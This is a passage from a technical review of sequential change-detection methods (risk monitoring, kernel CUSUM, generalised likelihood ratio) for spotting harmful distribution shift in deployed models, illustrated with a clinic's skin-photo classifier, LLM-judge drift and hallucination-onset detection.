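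Even a rise in the error rate may not call for action. Zheng, Wiberg and Zhu (2026), in *Deciding When to Decide*, give the example of police districts drawn to balance demand. If demand grows evenly across a city, the workload rises but the old boundaries are still the best ones, which is no longer true if demand moves from one neighbourhood to another. Their test estimates how much worse the current decision is than the best available one. In the clinic, a run of difficult lesions could raise the error rate of every possible classifier, in which case retraining would not help. Warning the dermatologists might still be useful, so the right score to monitor depends on what the clinic would do after an alarm.

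The monitored loss also has to measure the performance that matters. Darabi, Jalali and colleagues (2026) monitored models that estimate how a radio channel distorts a signal in *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models*. They hid some of the known reference signals from the model, had it reconstruct them, and ran a CUSUM on the reconstruction error, which needs no labels. But lower reconstruction error did not mean fewer failed data blocks. When they used this error to choose between models in a simulation with changing conditions, 33% to 39% of blocks failed, against 16% to 17% with a conventional method.

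### Tracking the error rate when labels arrive

Podkopaev and Ramdas call the expected loss the risk, and their method is *risk monitoring*. Let $R_0$ be the risk before deployment, $R_i$ the risk on observation $i$ afterwards, and $\varepsilon$ the increase that the owner will tolerate. The monitor tests whether the running average of the risk ever exceeds the tolerated level:

$$\bar R_t=\frac1t\sum_{i=1}^{t}R_i \;>\; R_0+\varepsilon \quad\text{for some } t .$$

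None of these risks is known exactly, so the method computes an upper confidence bound $U_0$ on $R_0$ from labelled reference data and a lower confidence bound $L_t$ on $\bar R_t$ that holds at all times simultaneously. It raises an alarm when $L_t>U_0+\varepsilon$. If the two bounds fail with probability at most $\delta_S$ and $\delta_T$ respectively, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most $\delta_S+\delta_T$. The guarantee requires independent observations and a bounded loss but no model of the shift, which may be gradual. Using confidence bounds makes the method less sensitive. With 1,000 reference points, the upper bound in the simulations was about 2.5 percentage points above the estimate, and the tolerance $\varepsilon$ is added to that gap.

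Like the brightness monitor that averaged everything since launch, the running average reacts slowly because old data dilute the new. If the error rate rises from 10% to 40% and the tolerance is five points, a clinic with 10,000 old photographs needs more than 2,000 new ones before the average passes 15%, even if it knows every risk exactly. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest Lorden's remedy of starting a fresh test at every observation, which guarantees a minimum ARL instead of limiting the probability of ever raising a false alarm. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) instead tests whether the expected loss at any single step exceeds a fixed level, so the hypothesis no longer involves an average.

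### Few labels, or none

Without labels, a monitor needs a substitute for the loss. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) trains a second model to predict the first model's error from the input, then tracks the share of inputs with a high predicted error. The second model only needs to rank inputs roughly. In the paper's experiments, it explained less than 30% of the variance in the errors, but a cut-off could still be set so that fewer than 20% of the flagged inputs had a low true error (false discoveries). On shifted data, this share was almost always below 25%, though it sometimes reached 40%.

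Their guarantee against false alarms assumes that the share of inputs that are false discoveries does not grow after deployment, which nobody can check without labels. The guarantee also does not cover detection. For example, if the second model's predictions depended only on the classifier's confidence, the camera in the constructed example would not change them.

*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) describes a different signal for models that classify rows of a table. The method briefly retrains the model's last part to contradict its own predictions on a new batch while staying correct on labelled reference data. These goals conflict less when the model is unsure about the batch than when the batch is familiar, so the loss on the reference data ends up lower, and an unusually low loss triggers the alarm. Across 14 datasets, the method matched or beat 15 others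 at detecting harmful shifts and was much less prone to raise alarms on harmless ones. The proof that the loss falls covers only extreme shifts, and the condition it relies on did not hold on any of the ten benchmarks where it was estimated.

A few labels remove the need for such assumptions. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, give the monitor one labelled and 15 unlabelled inputs at each step. An auxiliary model, which may be the deployed model itself, guesses the missing labels. The estimate of the risk at one step is

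$$\hat R = \underbrace{\ell(f(x),y)}_{\text{true loss}} \;+\; \eta\Big(\underbrace{\tfrac1{15}\sum_{j=1}^{15}\ell(f(\tilde x_j),\tilde y_j)}_{\text{guessed labels, 15 inputs}}-\underbrace{\ell(f(x),\tilde y)}_{\text{guessed label, labelled input}}\Big),$$

where $f$ is the deployed model, $y$ the true label, $\tilde y$ a guessed one and $\eta$ the weight on the guesses. The two terms in the bracket have the same mean, however bad the guesses are, so they cancel on average and $\hat R$ is unbiased. Good guesses make it less noisy, because the labelled input's guessed loss offsets much of the chance variation in its true loss. Zhang and colleagues choose $\eta$ from past data only, put $\hat R$ into the risk-monitoring bounds, and keep the limit on false alarms without assumptions about the auxiliary model.

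In a test on a classifier of small images with gradually increasing noise, the true running risk crossed the tolerated level at step 600. The new method raised its alarm at about step 760 and the labels-only method at about step 800, while a label-free method raised none during the test. In a question-answering test with a language model, the risk crossed the tolerated level at step 280, and the new and labels-only methods raised alarms at about steps 500 and 530, respectively. The alarm came earlier with better guesses, at step 509 with the weakest of five auxiliary models and at step 450 with the strongest. These runs allowed a false-alarm probability of 25%, and a stricter limit would lengthen all the delays.

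The gain over labels alone is modest, partly because the confidence bound must allow for a wider range of estimates. Suppose the true and guessed losses each average 0.4 and have a correlation of 0.8. The best $\eta$ is then 0.75, which reduces the variance of each step's estimate from 0.24 to 0.096. However, the estimate can now lie anywhere between $-0.75$ and $1.75$ instead of between 0 and 1.

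### Conversations with a language model

Monitoring a chatbot also requires choosing what counts as one observation. Xie (2026) proposes recording each interaction as a triple $X_t=(P_t,R_t,U_t)$: the prompt with its context, the response, and any feedback from the user or a software tool. A function reduces the interaction and its history to a score $S_t=\phi_t(X_t,X_{t-1},\dots,X_1)$, which the detector monitors. The score might record user corrections, agreement with retrieved documents or errors for one group of users. The scores are not independent, because users react to earlier answers, so Xie suggests looking for a change in the distribution of the score given the past. She recommends building scores from the visible record, since a model's internal activations are often unavailable. The proposal is a framework, and the paper includes no experiments.

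The score often comes from a second language model, known as a judge, that rates the answers. Its ratings can reveal a fall in quality without human labels, but they can also rise or fall because the provider has updated the judge without notice, even if the product has stayed the same. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates the two causes with 200 anchor items that people have already rated. The current judge rates one of them again after every few ordinary items. A change in the product cannot affect the anchors, so a change in their ratings points to the judge.

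Li tested this on ratings of assistant answers and of summaries, with 60 simulated streams for each condition. When a newer model replaced the judge, the monitor detected the change from the anchors in all 60 streams of answers and in 50 of 60 streams of summaries. It never attributed the change to the product, partly because the new judge was more lenient and the product monitor reacted only to falling ratings. A stricter prompt for the judge was a harder test, and Li's method correctly identified the judge as the source in 110 of 120 streams of answers and in every stream of summaries. When Li artificially lowered the judge's ratings and used only 50 anchors and a quarter of the re-ratings, the monitor wrongly attributed the drop to the product in 48 of 60 streams of answers.

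Li also found that a monitor that pooled all topics missed a fall in quality confined to one topic, whatever share of items the expensive judge rated, but separate monitors for each topic could detect it. A rolling test at the 5% level, repeated after every anchor rating, gave a false alarm on 75% of Li's unchanged streams of answers.

### The onset of a hallucination

The stream can also be the tokens (words or word fragments) of a single answer from a language model. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) treats the start of a false or unsupported passage as the change point. The data are 2,700 test answers from RAGTruth, where people marked the hallucinated passages; 943 answers contain at least one. For each token, the detector receives 33 numbers, including the probability that the generating model gave the token and a measure of whether the source text supports it.

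Itkin estimates the KL divergence between hallucinated and faithful tokens at about 3.5. At an ARL of 100 tokens, Lorden's bound then gives a minimum delay of $\ln 100/3.5\approx1.3$ tokens. This is a rough benchmark, because the bound is exact only in the limit of rare false alarms, and the 3.5 estimate treats the 33 numbers as independent and Gaussian. Another estimator gave 2.8, which raises the bound to 1.6 tokens.

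The learned detector is a recurrent neural network, which carries a summary of earlier tokens forward as it reads. It outputs the log-odds that the current token is hallucinated. Subtracting an allowance halfway between the average log-odds of faithful and hallucinated tokens gives the CUSUM increment. Itkin set every detector's threshold to give an ARL of 100 tokens on answers without hallucinations:

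| Detector | Mean delay among onsets caught | Share of onsets caught |
|---|---|---|
| Linear score, one token at a time | 30.8 tokens | 31% |
| Nonlinear score, one token at a time | 17.9 tokens | 40% |
| Learned CUSUM | 11.5 tokens | 24% |

The delays exclude onsets that a detector missed, and the learned CUSUM missed more than the others, so part of its apparent speed may come from catching a different, easier set of onsets. When Itkin counted each miss as a delay lasting to the end of the answer, the average delay was between 56 and 66 tokens. The false-alarm rate is also high for practical use. An answer has about 120 tokens, so an ARL of 100 means roughly one false alarm per answer.

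Most of the improvement over the linear detector came from the score. Replacing the linear score with a nonlinear one saved 12.9 tokens, adding up the evidence saved another 4.5, and the recurrent network's use of context saved 1.9, which was within the noise. Itkin explains the remaining gap to the bound with a formula for a CUSUM whose increment $Y$ need not be a log-likelihood ratio:

$$\text{delay}\approx\frac{\ln \mathrm{ARL}}{\omega\,\mathbb{E}_1[Y]},\qquad \text{where } \omega>0 \text{ solves } \mathbb{E}_0\big[e^{\omega Y}\big]=1 .$$

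The product $\omega\,\mathbb{E}_1[Y]$ is the rate at which usable evidence accumulates in the score. It never exceeds the KL divergence, and equals it only when $Y$ is proportional to the log-likelihood ratio. The learned score has a rate of 0.78, compared with 3.5 for the full set of features. A rate of 0.78 predicts a delay of 5.9 tokens, but the observed delay is about 11. Although the formula ignores the strong correlation between the scores of neighbouring tokens, the standard correction for it predicts a delay of about 126 tokens, which is far too long. According to Itkin, both formulas describe long runs, whereas the detector catches an onset before the correlation, which lasts about 22 tokens, has died away. Rescaling the score changes $\omega$ and $Y$ in opposite directions and leaves the rate the same, so better calibration of the confidence cannot shorten the delay.

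The network learned its score from human-labelled tokens in the same collection, whose training part has about two million tokens. It therefore had examples from before and after the change point, whereas the clinic has no photographs from its next camera.

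## Comparing the stream with reference samples: kernel CUSUM

A clinic with no photographs from its next camera can still check whether its latest photographs resemble the stored ones as closely as the stored ones resemble each other. Kernel CUSUM uses this comparison as the increment in Page's running sum. It replaces the log-likelihood ratio, which requires $f_1$, with an estimate of the distance between the stream and the reference sample.

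### A distance computed from samples

A kernel $k(x,y)$ is a function that measures how similar two observations are. The Gaussian kernel $k(x,y)=e^{-(x-y)^2/2}$ equals 1 for identical scores, 0.61 for scores one unit apart and 0.14 for scores two units apart. For photographs, $x$ and $y$ would usually be embeddings, with the squared distance taken over all their coordinates. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the average similarity within each distribution with the average similarity between them:

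$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(f_0,f_1)=\mathbb{E}\,k(X,X')+\mathbb{E}\,k(Y,Y')-2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(X,Y),$$

where $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from $f_1$, and $Y$ and $Y'$ from $f_0$. In the running example, two scores from the same camera have an average similarity of 0.5774, and two scores from different cameras 0.4887. The squared MMD is therefore $2\times0.5774-2\times0.4887\approx0.177$.

With a Gaussian kernel, the MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so it also responds to changes that don't affect the mean. If the new camera halved the standard deviation of the scores, the squared MMD would be 0.061. The two-sided CUSUM needed more than a billion photographs on average to detect that change.

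The simplest estimate needs only two scores from the stream and two from the reference sample:

$$g=k(x_1,x_2)+k(y_1,y_2)-k(x_1,y_2)-k(x_2,y_1).$$

The first two terms estimate the similarity within each distribution, and the last two estimate the similarity between them. The function $g$ is an unbiased estimate of $\mathrm{MMD}^2$. It can be negative, and when nothing has changed its distribution is symmetric about zero.

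### Flynn and Yoo's algorithm

Flynn and Yoo (2019), in *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm*, put this estimate into Page's recursion and named the result KCUSUM. The user chooses a kernel, a threshold $h$ and an allowance $\delta>0$, and the algorithm proceeds as follows:

1. Set the running sum $Z$ to zero.
2. For each new score $x_n$, draw one reference score $y_n$.
3. If $n$ is odd, leave $Z$ unchanged and wait for the next score.
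4. If $n$ is even, compute $g$ from the last two stream scores and the last two reference scores, and form the increment $v_n=g-\delta$.
5. Replace $Z$ with $\max\{0,Z+v_n\}$, and raise an alarm if it exceeds $h$.

Before a change, the stream and the reference scores have the same distribution, so $g$ has mean zero and the drift of the statistic is $-\delta$. After a change, the drift is $\mathrm{MMD}^2(f_0,f_1)-\delta$. Without the allowance $\delta$, the sum would not tend downward before a change and would wander up to any threshold. With the allowance, the algorithm can in principle detect any change whose MMD exceeds $\sqrt\delta$. For $\delta=1/32$ in the running example, these changes include any shift in the mean of more than 0.41 standard deviations.

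One increment takes a few lines to compute. Photographs 11 and 12 had scores of 1.2 and 2.0, and suppose the reference draws are 0.2 and −0.5. Then

$$g=e^{-0.8^2/2}+e^{-0.7^2/2}-e^{-1.7^2/2}-e^{-1.8^2/2}=0.726+0.783-0.236-0.198=1.075,$$

and the increment is $1.075-0.031=1.044$. The table runs KCUSUM on all twelve scores from the earlier example, with invented reference draws. The new camera is in use from photograph 5.

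| Photographs | Stream scores | Reference scores | $g$ | $Z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 0.3, −0.8 | 1.1, −0.4 | −0.08 | 0 |
| 3, 4 | 1.1, 0.2 | −0.9, 0.5 | −0.34 | 0 |
| 5, 6 | 1.4, 0.7 | 0.1, −1.3 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| 7, 8 | 2.1, −0.1 | −0.2, 0.8 | −0.73 | 0 |
| 9, 10 | 1.9, 0.4 | 0.6, −0.7 | −0.26 | 0 |
| 11, 12 | 1.2, 2.0 | 0.2, −0.5 | 1.08 | 1.04 |

Two of the four estimates after the change are negative, and the sum has twice returned to zero. After a shift of 1, $g$ has a mean of 0.177 but a standard deviation of 0.63, so a single pair of photographs provides very little evidence. The likelihood-ratio CUSUM had already raised an alarm on the same scores.

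Flynn and Yoo illustrate the method with one simulated stream whose variance rises from 1 to 4 at observation 200. KCUSUM, with $\delta=1/40$ and $h=5$, raised an alarm at observation 225. A CUSUM that used both true distributions, with $h=10$, raised one at observation 212. The 13-observation difference does not measure the extra delay from not knowing $f_1$, because it comes from a single run of each detector and Flynn and Yoo did not match the detectors' ARLs.

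### Why the bounds cannot set the threshold

The ARL bound follows Lorden's argument for the classical CUSUM, with one test starting at every pair. If some $r>0$ satisfies $\mathbb{E}_\infty[e^{r(g-\delta)}]\le1$, each test has a probability of at most $e^{-rh}$ of ever exceeding $h$, so the ARL is at least $2e^{rh}$ observations. Flynn and Yoo find a suitable $r$ for any kernel whose absolute value never exceeds a constant $K$. The delay bound is again the threshold divided by the drift, plus a term for the overshoot. The results are

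$$\mathrm{ARL}\;\ge\;2\exp\!\left(\frac{h}{4K}\ln\!\Big(1+\frac{\delta}{4K}\Big)\right),\qquad \mathrm{WADD}\;\le\;\frac{2h}{\mathrm{MMD}^2-\delta}+\frac{8K^2}{(\mathrm{MMD}^2-\delta)^2}.$$

As with the classical CUSUM, the ARL grows at least exponentially with the threshold and the delay at most linearly.

Flynn and Yoo plot the bounds for $K=0.5$, $\delta=1/32$ and $\mathrm{MMD}^2=1/6$. With these values, guaranteeing an ARL of 10,000 requires a threshold of about 1,100, because the exponent in the ARL bound is only $0.00775h$. The delay bound at that threshold is about 16,300 observations, which is longer than the guaranteed ARL. The bounds prove that the algorithm works, but they are too loose to help choose $h$.

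The bounds are loose in the running example, where $K=1$. With $\delta=1/32$, the bound requires a threshold of about 4,400 to guarantee an ARL of 10,000, whereas Siegmund's formula, applied to pairs of photographs using the pre-change standard deviation of $g$ (0.54), gives about 16. The proof allows the variance of $g$ to be as large as 16, but it is 0.29 here, which accounts for a factor of 54 of the difference. The proof also uses a value of $r$ half as large as its inequality permits, which accounts for another factor of 2. In practice, users therefore find the threshold by simulation.

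### Four simulated changes

Flynn and Yoo tested KCUSUM on vectors of four numbers, using the Gaussian kernel. Before the change, each component followed a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/2. They simulated 5,000 streams without a change to estimate the ARL, and 5,000 that changed at the first observation to estimate the delay. The four tasks were:

- a shift of the mean from 0 to 1 in every component;
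- an increase in the variance of every component from 1/2 to 2;
- a rescaling of one randomly chosen component of each observation;
- a change from the normal distribution to a uniform one.

The allowance was 1/128 for the first three tasks and 1/512 for the last. In all four, the delay grew roughly with the logarithm of the ARL. Each task was harder than the one before it, and the first two were much easier than the last.

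The squared MMD partly explains this order. It is 0.32 for the shift in the mean and 0.13 for the change in variance. The uniform task does not fit as printed. Its interval, from $-1/(2\sqrt3)$ to $1/(2\sqrt3)$, gives a variance of 1/36, far below the original 1/2, and a squared MMD of 0.29, which would make the task almost as easy as detecting the shift in the mean. A uniform distribution with variance 1/2 would give a squared MMD of 0.0028, only slightly above the allowance of 1/512, or about 0.0020. This fits the reported difficulty much better, so the printed interval is probably a misprint.

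### The price of the allowance

A large allowance lowers the threshold needed for a given ARL, but it also reduces the drift after a change and can make it negative. If $\delta\ge2K$ and the kernel is nonnegative, no increment is positive, so the detector never raises an alarm. The next table applies Siegmund's formula to the running example, with the threshold set to give an ARL of 10,000 in every row. At 40 photographs a day, this is about one false alarm per working year.

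| Allowance $\delta$ | Smallest mean shift with upward drift | Delay, shift of 1 | Delay, shift of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.031 | 0.41 | 220 | 1,100 |
| 0.089 | 0.69 | 160 | 1,400 |
| 0.15 | 0.91 | 170 | 1,800 |
| 0.25 | 1.21 | 210 | 2,300 |

The allowance in the second row is half the squared MMD for a shift of 1, much as the classical CUSUM's allowance is half the shift. A smaller allowance delays detection by 60 photographs if the shift is large but speeds it up by 300 if the shift is small, so it is again safer to guess low.

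All these delays are long compared with those of a CUSUM designed for the right shift, which are 15 photographs for a shift of 1 and 49 for a shift of 0.5. KCUSUM's advantage is that the same settings also work for changes nobody planned for. With $\delta=0.031$, it would detect the halved standard deviation after about 940 photographs, or five weeks' work.

### Choosing the kernel

The kernel determines which changes produce a drift. *Change Detection in Probability Flow ODE* (2026) explains that a linear kernel responds only to changes in the mean, and a polynomial kernel of degree $p$ only to changes in moments up to order $p$. Gaussian, Laplace and inverse multiquadric kernels are *characteristic*, meaning that the MMD between any two different distributions is positive.

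A positive MMD can still be too small to be useful. The Gaussian kernel $k(x,y)=e^{-(x-y)^2/(2\sigma^2)}$ has a bandwidth $\sigma$, which sets how far apart two observations can be and still count as similar. For the scores in the running example, the following table gives the squared MMD divided by the standard deviation of $g$ before the change. Larger values allow faster detection.

| Bandwidth | Mean rises from 0 to 1 | Standard deviation rises from 1 to 2 |
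|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.03 |

With a very narrow bandwidth, nearly all pairs of scores count as completely different, so $g$ is usually close to zero and occasionally large. With a very wide bandwidth, the kernel behaves like a linear kernel, which is very sensitive to shifts in the mean but almost insensitive to changes in spread.

The usual compromise is the *median heuristic*, which sets the bandwidth to the median distance between reference observations, here 0.95. *Online Kernel CUSUM for Change-Point Detection* (Wei and Xie, 2022) tested bandwidths of half, 10 times and 100 times the median on 20-dimensional data, and all three gave longer detection delays than the median itself. *Adaptive online kernel changepoint detection* (Jiang and Bodenham, 2026) reports that the heuristic makes thresholds broadly similar across pre-change distributions,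 but the user must still calibrate them.

The MMD has two further weaknesses that no choice of bandwidth removes. It is poor at separating distributions that differ only in fine detail, such as narrow ripples in a density. It can also shrink rapidly as the dimension grows. Wei and Xie cite work showing that it falls exponentially for Gaussian data with equal variance in all directions. Data that lie near a low-dimensional surface, such as images of handwritten digits, do not have this problem, which is a reason for the clinic to monitor a short embedding instead of thousands of pixels.

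### Finite references and dependent data

Flynn and Yoo's proof assumes a fresh reference score at every step, which makes the increments independent. A clinic that did this would use up 40 stored photographs a day, or 10,000 in a working year. In practice, monitors therefore reuse a finite set, and any sampling error in that set affects every later increment. If the stored scores happened to average 0.2 too high, the first detector in the allowance table would have an ARL of about 6,000 instead of 10,000 for as long as the clinic kept using that sample.

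Chen, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Model-Free Change Point Detection for Mixing Processes*, analyse a version that reuses its reference sample openly. MMD-CUSUM collects the stream in blocks of $r$ observations, computes the MMD between each block and the whole reference sample, and adds up the results after subtracting an allowance $\Delta$:

$$\hat s_t=\max_{1\le n\le t}\;\sum_{j=n}^{t}\big(\mathrm{MMD}[\text{block } j,\ \text{reference}]-\Delta\big).$$

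The increment uses the MMD itself, not its square, and the estimate is biased upward. A block of old-camera scores never matches the reference exactly, so its measured distance is positive even when nothing has changed. With independent scores and an unlimited reference sample, a block of 20 in the running example would have an average distance of at most 0.145. A shift of 1 has a true MMD of 0.42, so the allowance has to be above 0.145 and well below 0.42. Chen and colleagues suggest simulating the monitor on reference data with several allowances and choosing the smallest that gives an acceptable ARL.

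Their main result is for stationary processes in which neighbouring observations depend on each other and the dependence fades with distance, a property known as *mixing*. Under the strongest of their three conditions, the ARL grows at least exponentially with the threshold, as it does for independent data. Under the two weaker conditions, they can prove only that it grows at least exponentially with a power of the threshold. The delay grows linearly with the threshold in all three cases.

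In their simulations of a linear system with noisy measurements, the ARL grew exponentially even under the weaker conditions. This suggests that the weaker guarantee comes from the method of proof, not the detector. The tests used a reference sample of 10,000 observations, but each estimate averaged only 50 runs.

The stream would still not be stationary in a clinic where patients' ages vary through the day. Making each block a full working day would average out this cycle, but the detector could then raise an alarm only at the end of the day.

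Earlier work made stronger assumptions. *Change Detection of Markov Kernels with Unknown Pre and Post Change Kernel* (2022) introduced this type of statistic for Markov chains, where the next observation depends only on the current one. The statistic compares pairs of consecutive observations, so it can detect a change in how one observation follows another even if the distribution of single observations stays the same. *Data-Driven Quickest Change Detection in (Hidden) Markov Models* (2022) covers the case where the monitor sees only noisy measurements of the chain.

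### Using every pair and several windows

KCUSUM uses each photograph in only one pair, so it gets 25 pairs from a window of 50 photographs. Averaging over all 1,225 possible pairs, with a reference block of the same size, reduces the standard deviation of the MMD estimate by a factor of 7. This is the main reason later methods detect shifts faster.

*Scan B-Statistic for Kernel Change-Point Detection* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2015) had already introduced a detector that uses all the pairs. The detector compares the latest $B$ observations with $N$ reference blocks of the same size, averages the $N$ estimates, and divides by their standard deviation to give a statistic $Z_B(t)$. Its window length $B$ is fixed, however. Ten photographs after a change, a window of 50 still contains 40 from before it, which weaken the evidence. A window of 10 would avoid this but might be too short to detect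 a small change.

Wei and Xie's online kernel CUSUM computes the statistic for every window length from 2 to $w$ and raises an alarm when the largest value reaches a threshold $b$:

$$T=\inf\Big\{t:\max_{2\le B\le w}Z_B(t)\ge b\Big\}.$$

As in the classical CUSUM, the maximum ranges over possible change points. Dividing by the standard deviation makes statistics from different window lengths comparable.

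After a change, $Z_B$ grows by roughly $\rho\,\mathrm{MMD}^2$ for each post-change observation in the window, where $\rho$ is larger when the estimate is less noisy. The delay is therefore about $b/(\rho\,\mathrm{MMD}^2)$. It rises with the logarithm of the ARL, and the squared MMD replaces the KL divergence in the classical CUSUM's delay formula.

This also determines the longest useful window. If $w$ is shorter than the delay, the statistic levels off before reaching the threshold and the detector usually misses the change. Increasing $w$ beyond a moderate multiple of the logarithm of the ARL gains almost nothing. In Wei and Xie's simulations, performance was also stable once $N$ reached 15.

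They give a simple approximation that treats the statistic as normal, $\mathrm{ARL}\approx\sqrt{2\pi}\,b\,e^{b^2/2}/w$. For $w=50$ and an ARL of 1,000, it gives $b\approx4.1$. *Change Detection in Probability Flow ODE* points out that, without a change, the full MMD estimate behaves like a weighted sum of centred squared normal variables, which has a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution. Wei and Xie found that, with a correction for skewness, the formula was reasonably accurate for Gaussian data but less accurate for exponential or Laplace data, especially at long ARLs. They recommend using the result as a starting point for calibration.

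They simulated streams of 1,000 observations with the change at observation 100 and aimed for an ARL of 1,000. The table gives each method's mean delay over the streams in which it detected the change.

| New distribution (standard normal before) | Online kernel CUSUM | Scan B | KCUSUM | Streams KCUSUM missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixture, 20 dimensions | 28.6 | 35.4 | 296.3 | 20% |
| Gaussian mixture, 50 dimensions | 47.1 | 49.6 | 398.8 | 66% |
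| Laplace | 14.7 | 26.5 | 390.5 | 50% |
| Exponential | 20.7 | 32.8 | 384.6 | 43% |
| Uniform | 5.4 | 15.2 | 214.8 | 2% |

The other two kernel methods detected all of these changes. The classical CUSUM, which was given both distributions, needed 13.3 observations for the first mixture and 2.0 for the second. Not knowing $f_1$ therefore roughly doubled the delay in 20 dimensions and made it more than 20 times as long in 50 dimensions.

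The first row makes the kernel methods look somewhat better than they are. With an ARL of 1,000 and a constant risk of false alarms, about 10% of streams should have a false alarm before observation 100. In that row, 21% did with online kernel CUSUM and 16% with the classical CUSUM. In the last three rows, the figure for online kernel CUSUM was close to 10%.

On real data the results are mixed. With images of handwritten digits, Wei and Xie subtracted each digit's average image so that the methods could not detect the change from a difference in means. When the stream switched from zeros to twos, online kernel CUSUM needed 3.4 images on average to detect the change, against 24.3 for Scan B, and it was faster for most pairs of digits. On motion-sensor recordings of one person, it detected a change from walking to jogging after 37.7 readings, against 73.7 for Scan B and 635 for KCUSUM. But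 when the person stopped walking and stayed still, online kernel CUSUM missed the change in 8 of 10 trials, while Scan B detected it in all 10.

Online kernel CUSUM needs on the order of $Nw^2$ operations per observation, or 37,500 with $N=15$ and $w=50$, which is trivial for a clinic but not for a fast sensor. Jiang and Bodenham reduce the computation by turning each observation into a fixed-length vector of cosines and sines at random frequencies. Dot products of these vectors approximate the kernel, so their detector only updates a few running sums and never revisits old data. Using 5,000 random frequencies instead of 500 shortened the detection delay only slightly.

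### Evidence from applications

*An Evaluation of Real-time Adaptive Sampling Change Point Detection Algorithm using KCUSUM* (Saravanan, Siehien and colleagues, including Flynn and Yoo, 2024) applied the original algorithm to simulations of molecules. The three cases were colliding atoms with one component rescaled, a protein that partly deforms, and a small peptide that folds quickly. Detection delay again grew with the logarithm of the time to a false alarm.

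The evaluation gives little evidence of how well KCUSUM would do elsewhere. The 10,000 sequences for each case are copies of one dataset with random noise added, so they do not show how the delay varies from one simulation to another. The false-alarm times come only from runs where an alarm came before the real change, which leaves out the longest waits and makes the estimated ARL too short. The paper also identifies the hardest case inconsistently, as the deforming protein in its results and the folding peptide in its conclusion.

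*Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) tested a kernel monitor on models that predict trajectories and compared it with detectors that assume a form for $f_1$. None of the detectors was given the true post-change distribution. The kernel monitor's worst-case delay was 16.7 time steps. A CUSUM that assumed a Gaussian form took 25.8 steps because its likelihood ratio no longer matched the data. A robust CUSUM designed for a minimum shift took 16.4 steps, but only when its assumed shift was right.

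## Learning the new distribution as data arrive

Kernel CUSUM needs no model of the new camera, but it detects the change much more slowly than a CUSUM designed for the right shift. It also doesn't learn from the scores that arrive after the change. These are a growing sample from $f_1$, so a detector can estimate $f_1$ from them and use the estimate in the likelihood ratio. This is difficult because we don't know which photographs came from the new camera, and because an estimate fitted to a few ordinary scores always shows some apparent change.

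### Fitting a shift to every possible start date

The classical CUSUM takes the largest evidence over all start dates. The *generalised likelihood ratio* (GLR) also takes the largest over all values of an unknown parameter. If $f_1$ belongs to a family of densities $f_\theta$, the statistic is

$$G_n=\max_{1\le k\le n}\;\max_{\theta}\;\sum_{i=k}^{n}\log\frac{f_\theta(X_i)}{f_0(X_i)} .$$

In the running example, $f_0$ is $N(0,1)$ and $f_\theta$ is $N(\theta,1)$. For a segment of $m=n-k+1$ scores with sum $S$, the inner sum is $\theta S-m\theta^2/2$. It is largest when $\theta$ equals the segment's average, $\hat\theta=S/m$, so the segment's evidence is $S^2/(2m)$.

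Suppose the new camera raises the mean by 0.4 instead of 1. Subtracting 0.6 from the last eight of the twelve invented scores gives 0.3, −0.8, 1.1, 0.2, 0.8, 0.1, 1.5, −0.7, 1.3, −0.2, 0.6 and 1.4, with the new camera still in use from photograph 5. After photograph 12, some of the twelve candidates are:

| Start date $k$ | Scores $m$ | Sum $S$ | Fitted shift | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 5.6 | 0.47 | 1.31 |
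| 3 | 10 | 6.1 | 0.61 | 1.86 |
| 5 | 8 | 4.8 | 0.60 | 1.44 |
| 9 | 4 | 3.1 | 0.78 | 1.20 |
| 12 | 1 | 1.4 | 1.40 | 0.98 |

The largest value is 1.86, so the GLR places the change at photograph 3 and estimates the shift as 0.61. A CUSUM that used the true shift of 0.4 would have evidence of 1.64. The GLR's higher value is not an advantage, because fitting the shift to the data also raises the evidence when nothing has changed. The GLR therefore needs a higher threshold for the same ARL.

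For a version that looks only for increases, the ARL at threshold $g$ is approximately $7.2\,e^{g}/\sqrt{2g}$. The delay is approximately $(2/\theta^2)(g+1.166\,\theta-1.5)$, which is Siegmund's formula less half a unit of evidence, the average amount that the fitting adds. These approximations give the following delays:

| Detector | ARL 938, shift 0.4 | ARL 938, shift 1 | ARL 141,000, shift 0.4 | ARL 141,000, shift 1 |
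|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM designed for 1 | 60 | 10 | 305 | 20 |
| CUSUM designed for 0.4 | 43 | 13 | 104 | 28 |
| GLR | 64 | 12 | 130 | 22 |

At the short ARL, learning a shift of 0.4 takes about 20 extra photographs, and the GLR does no better than a CUSUM designed for the wrong shift. At the long ARL, the GLR's delay is within about a quarter of the better CUSUM's in both columns, whereas designing the CUSUM for the wrong shift triples the delay at a shift of 0.4. As the ARL increases, the extra delay from learning hardly grows, while the extra delay from a bad enough guess grows quickly.

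The GLR also needs more memory and computing. Page's recursion works because every candidate sum grows by the same increment, but in the GLR each start date has its own fitted shift, which changes with every new score. The monitor must therefore keep a sum for every start date, or 10,000 sums after a working year at 40 photographs a day. The usual remedy is to consider only the last $w$ start dates. Xie, Moustakides and Xie (2022), in *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection*, explain that this window must be at least as long as the detection delay, roughly $\ln\gamma/D(f_1\|f_0)$ for a target ARL of $\gamma$. For a shift of 0.4 and an ARL of 1,000, that is 86 photographs. The work per photograph is of order $w^2$ in general, because the monitor must apply each of the $w$ estimates to every observation in its segment. Gaussian scores need only order $w$, because each segment's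 statistic can be computed from the sum of its scores.

### Estimating from a recent window

Xie and colleagues propose a cheaper method, *window-limited CUSUM*, which keeps Page's recursion. It estimates the parameter once per photograph, from the $w$ photographs just before it:

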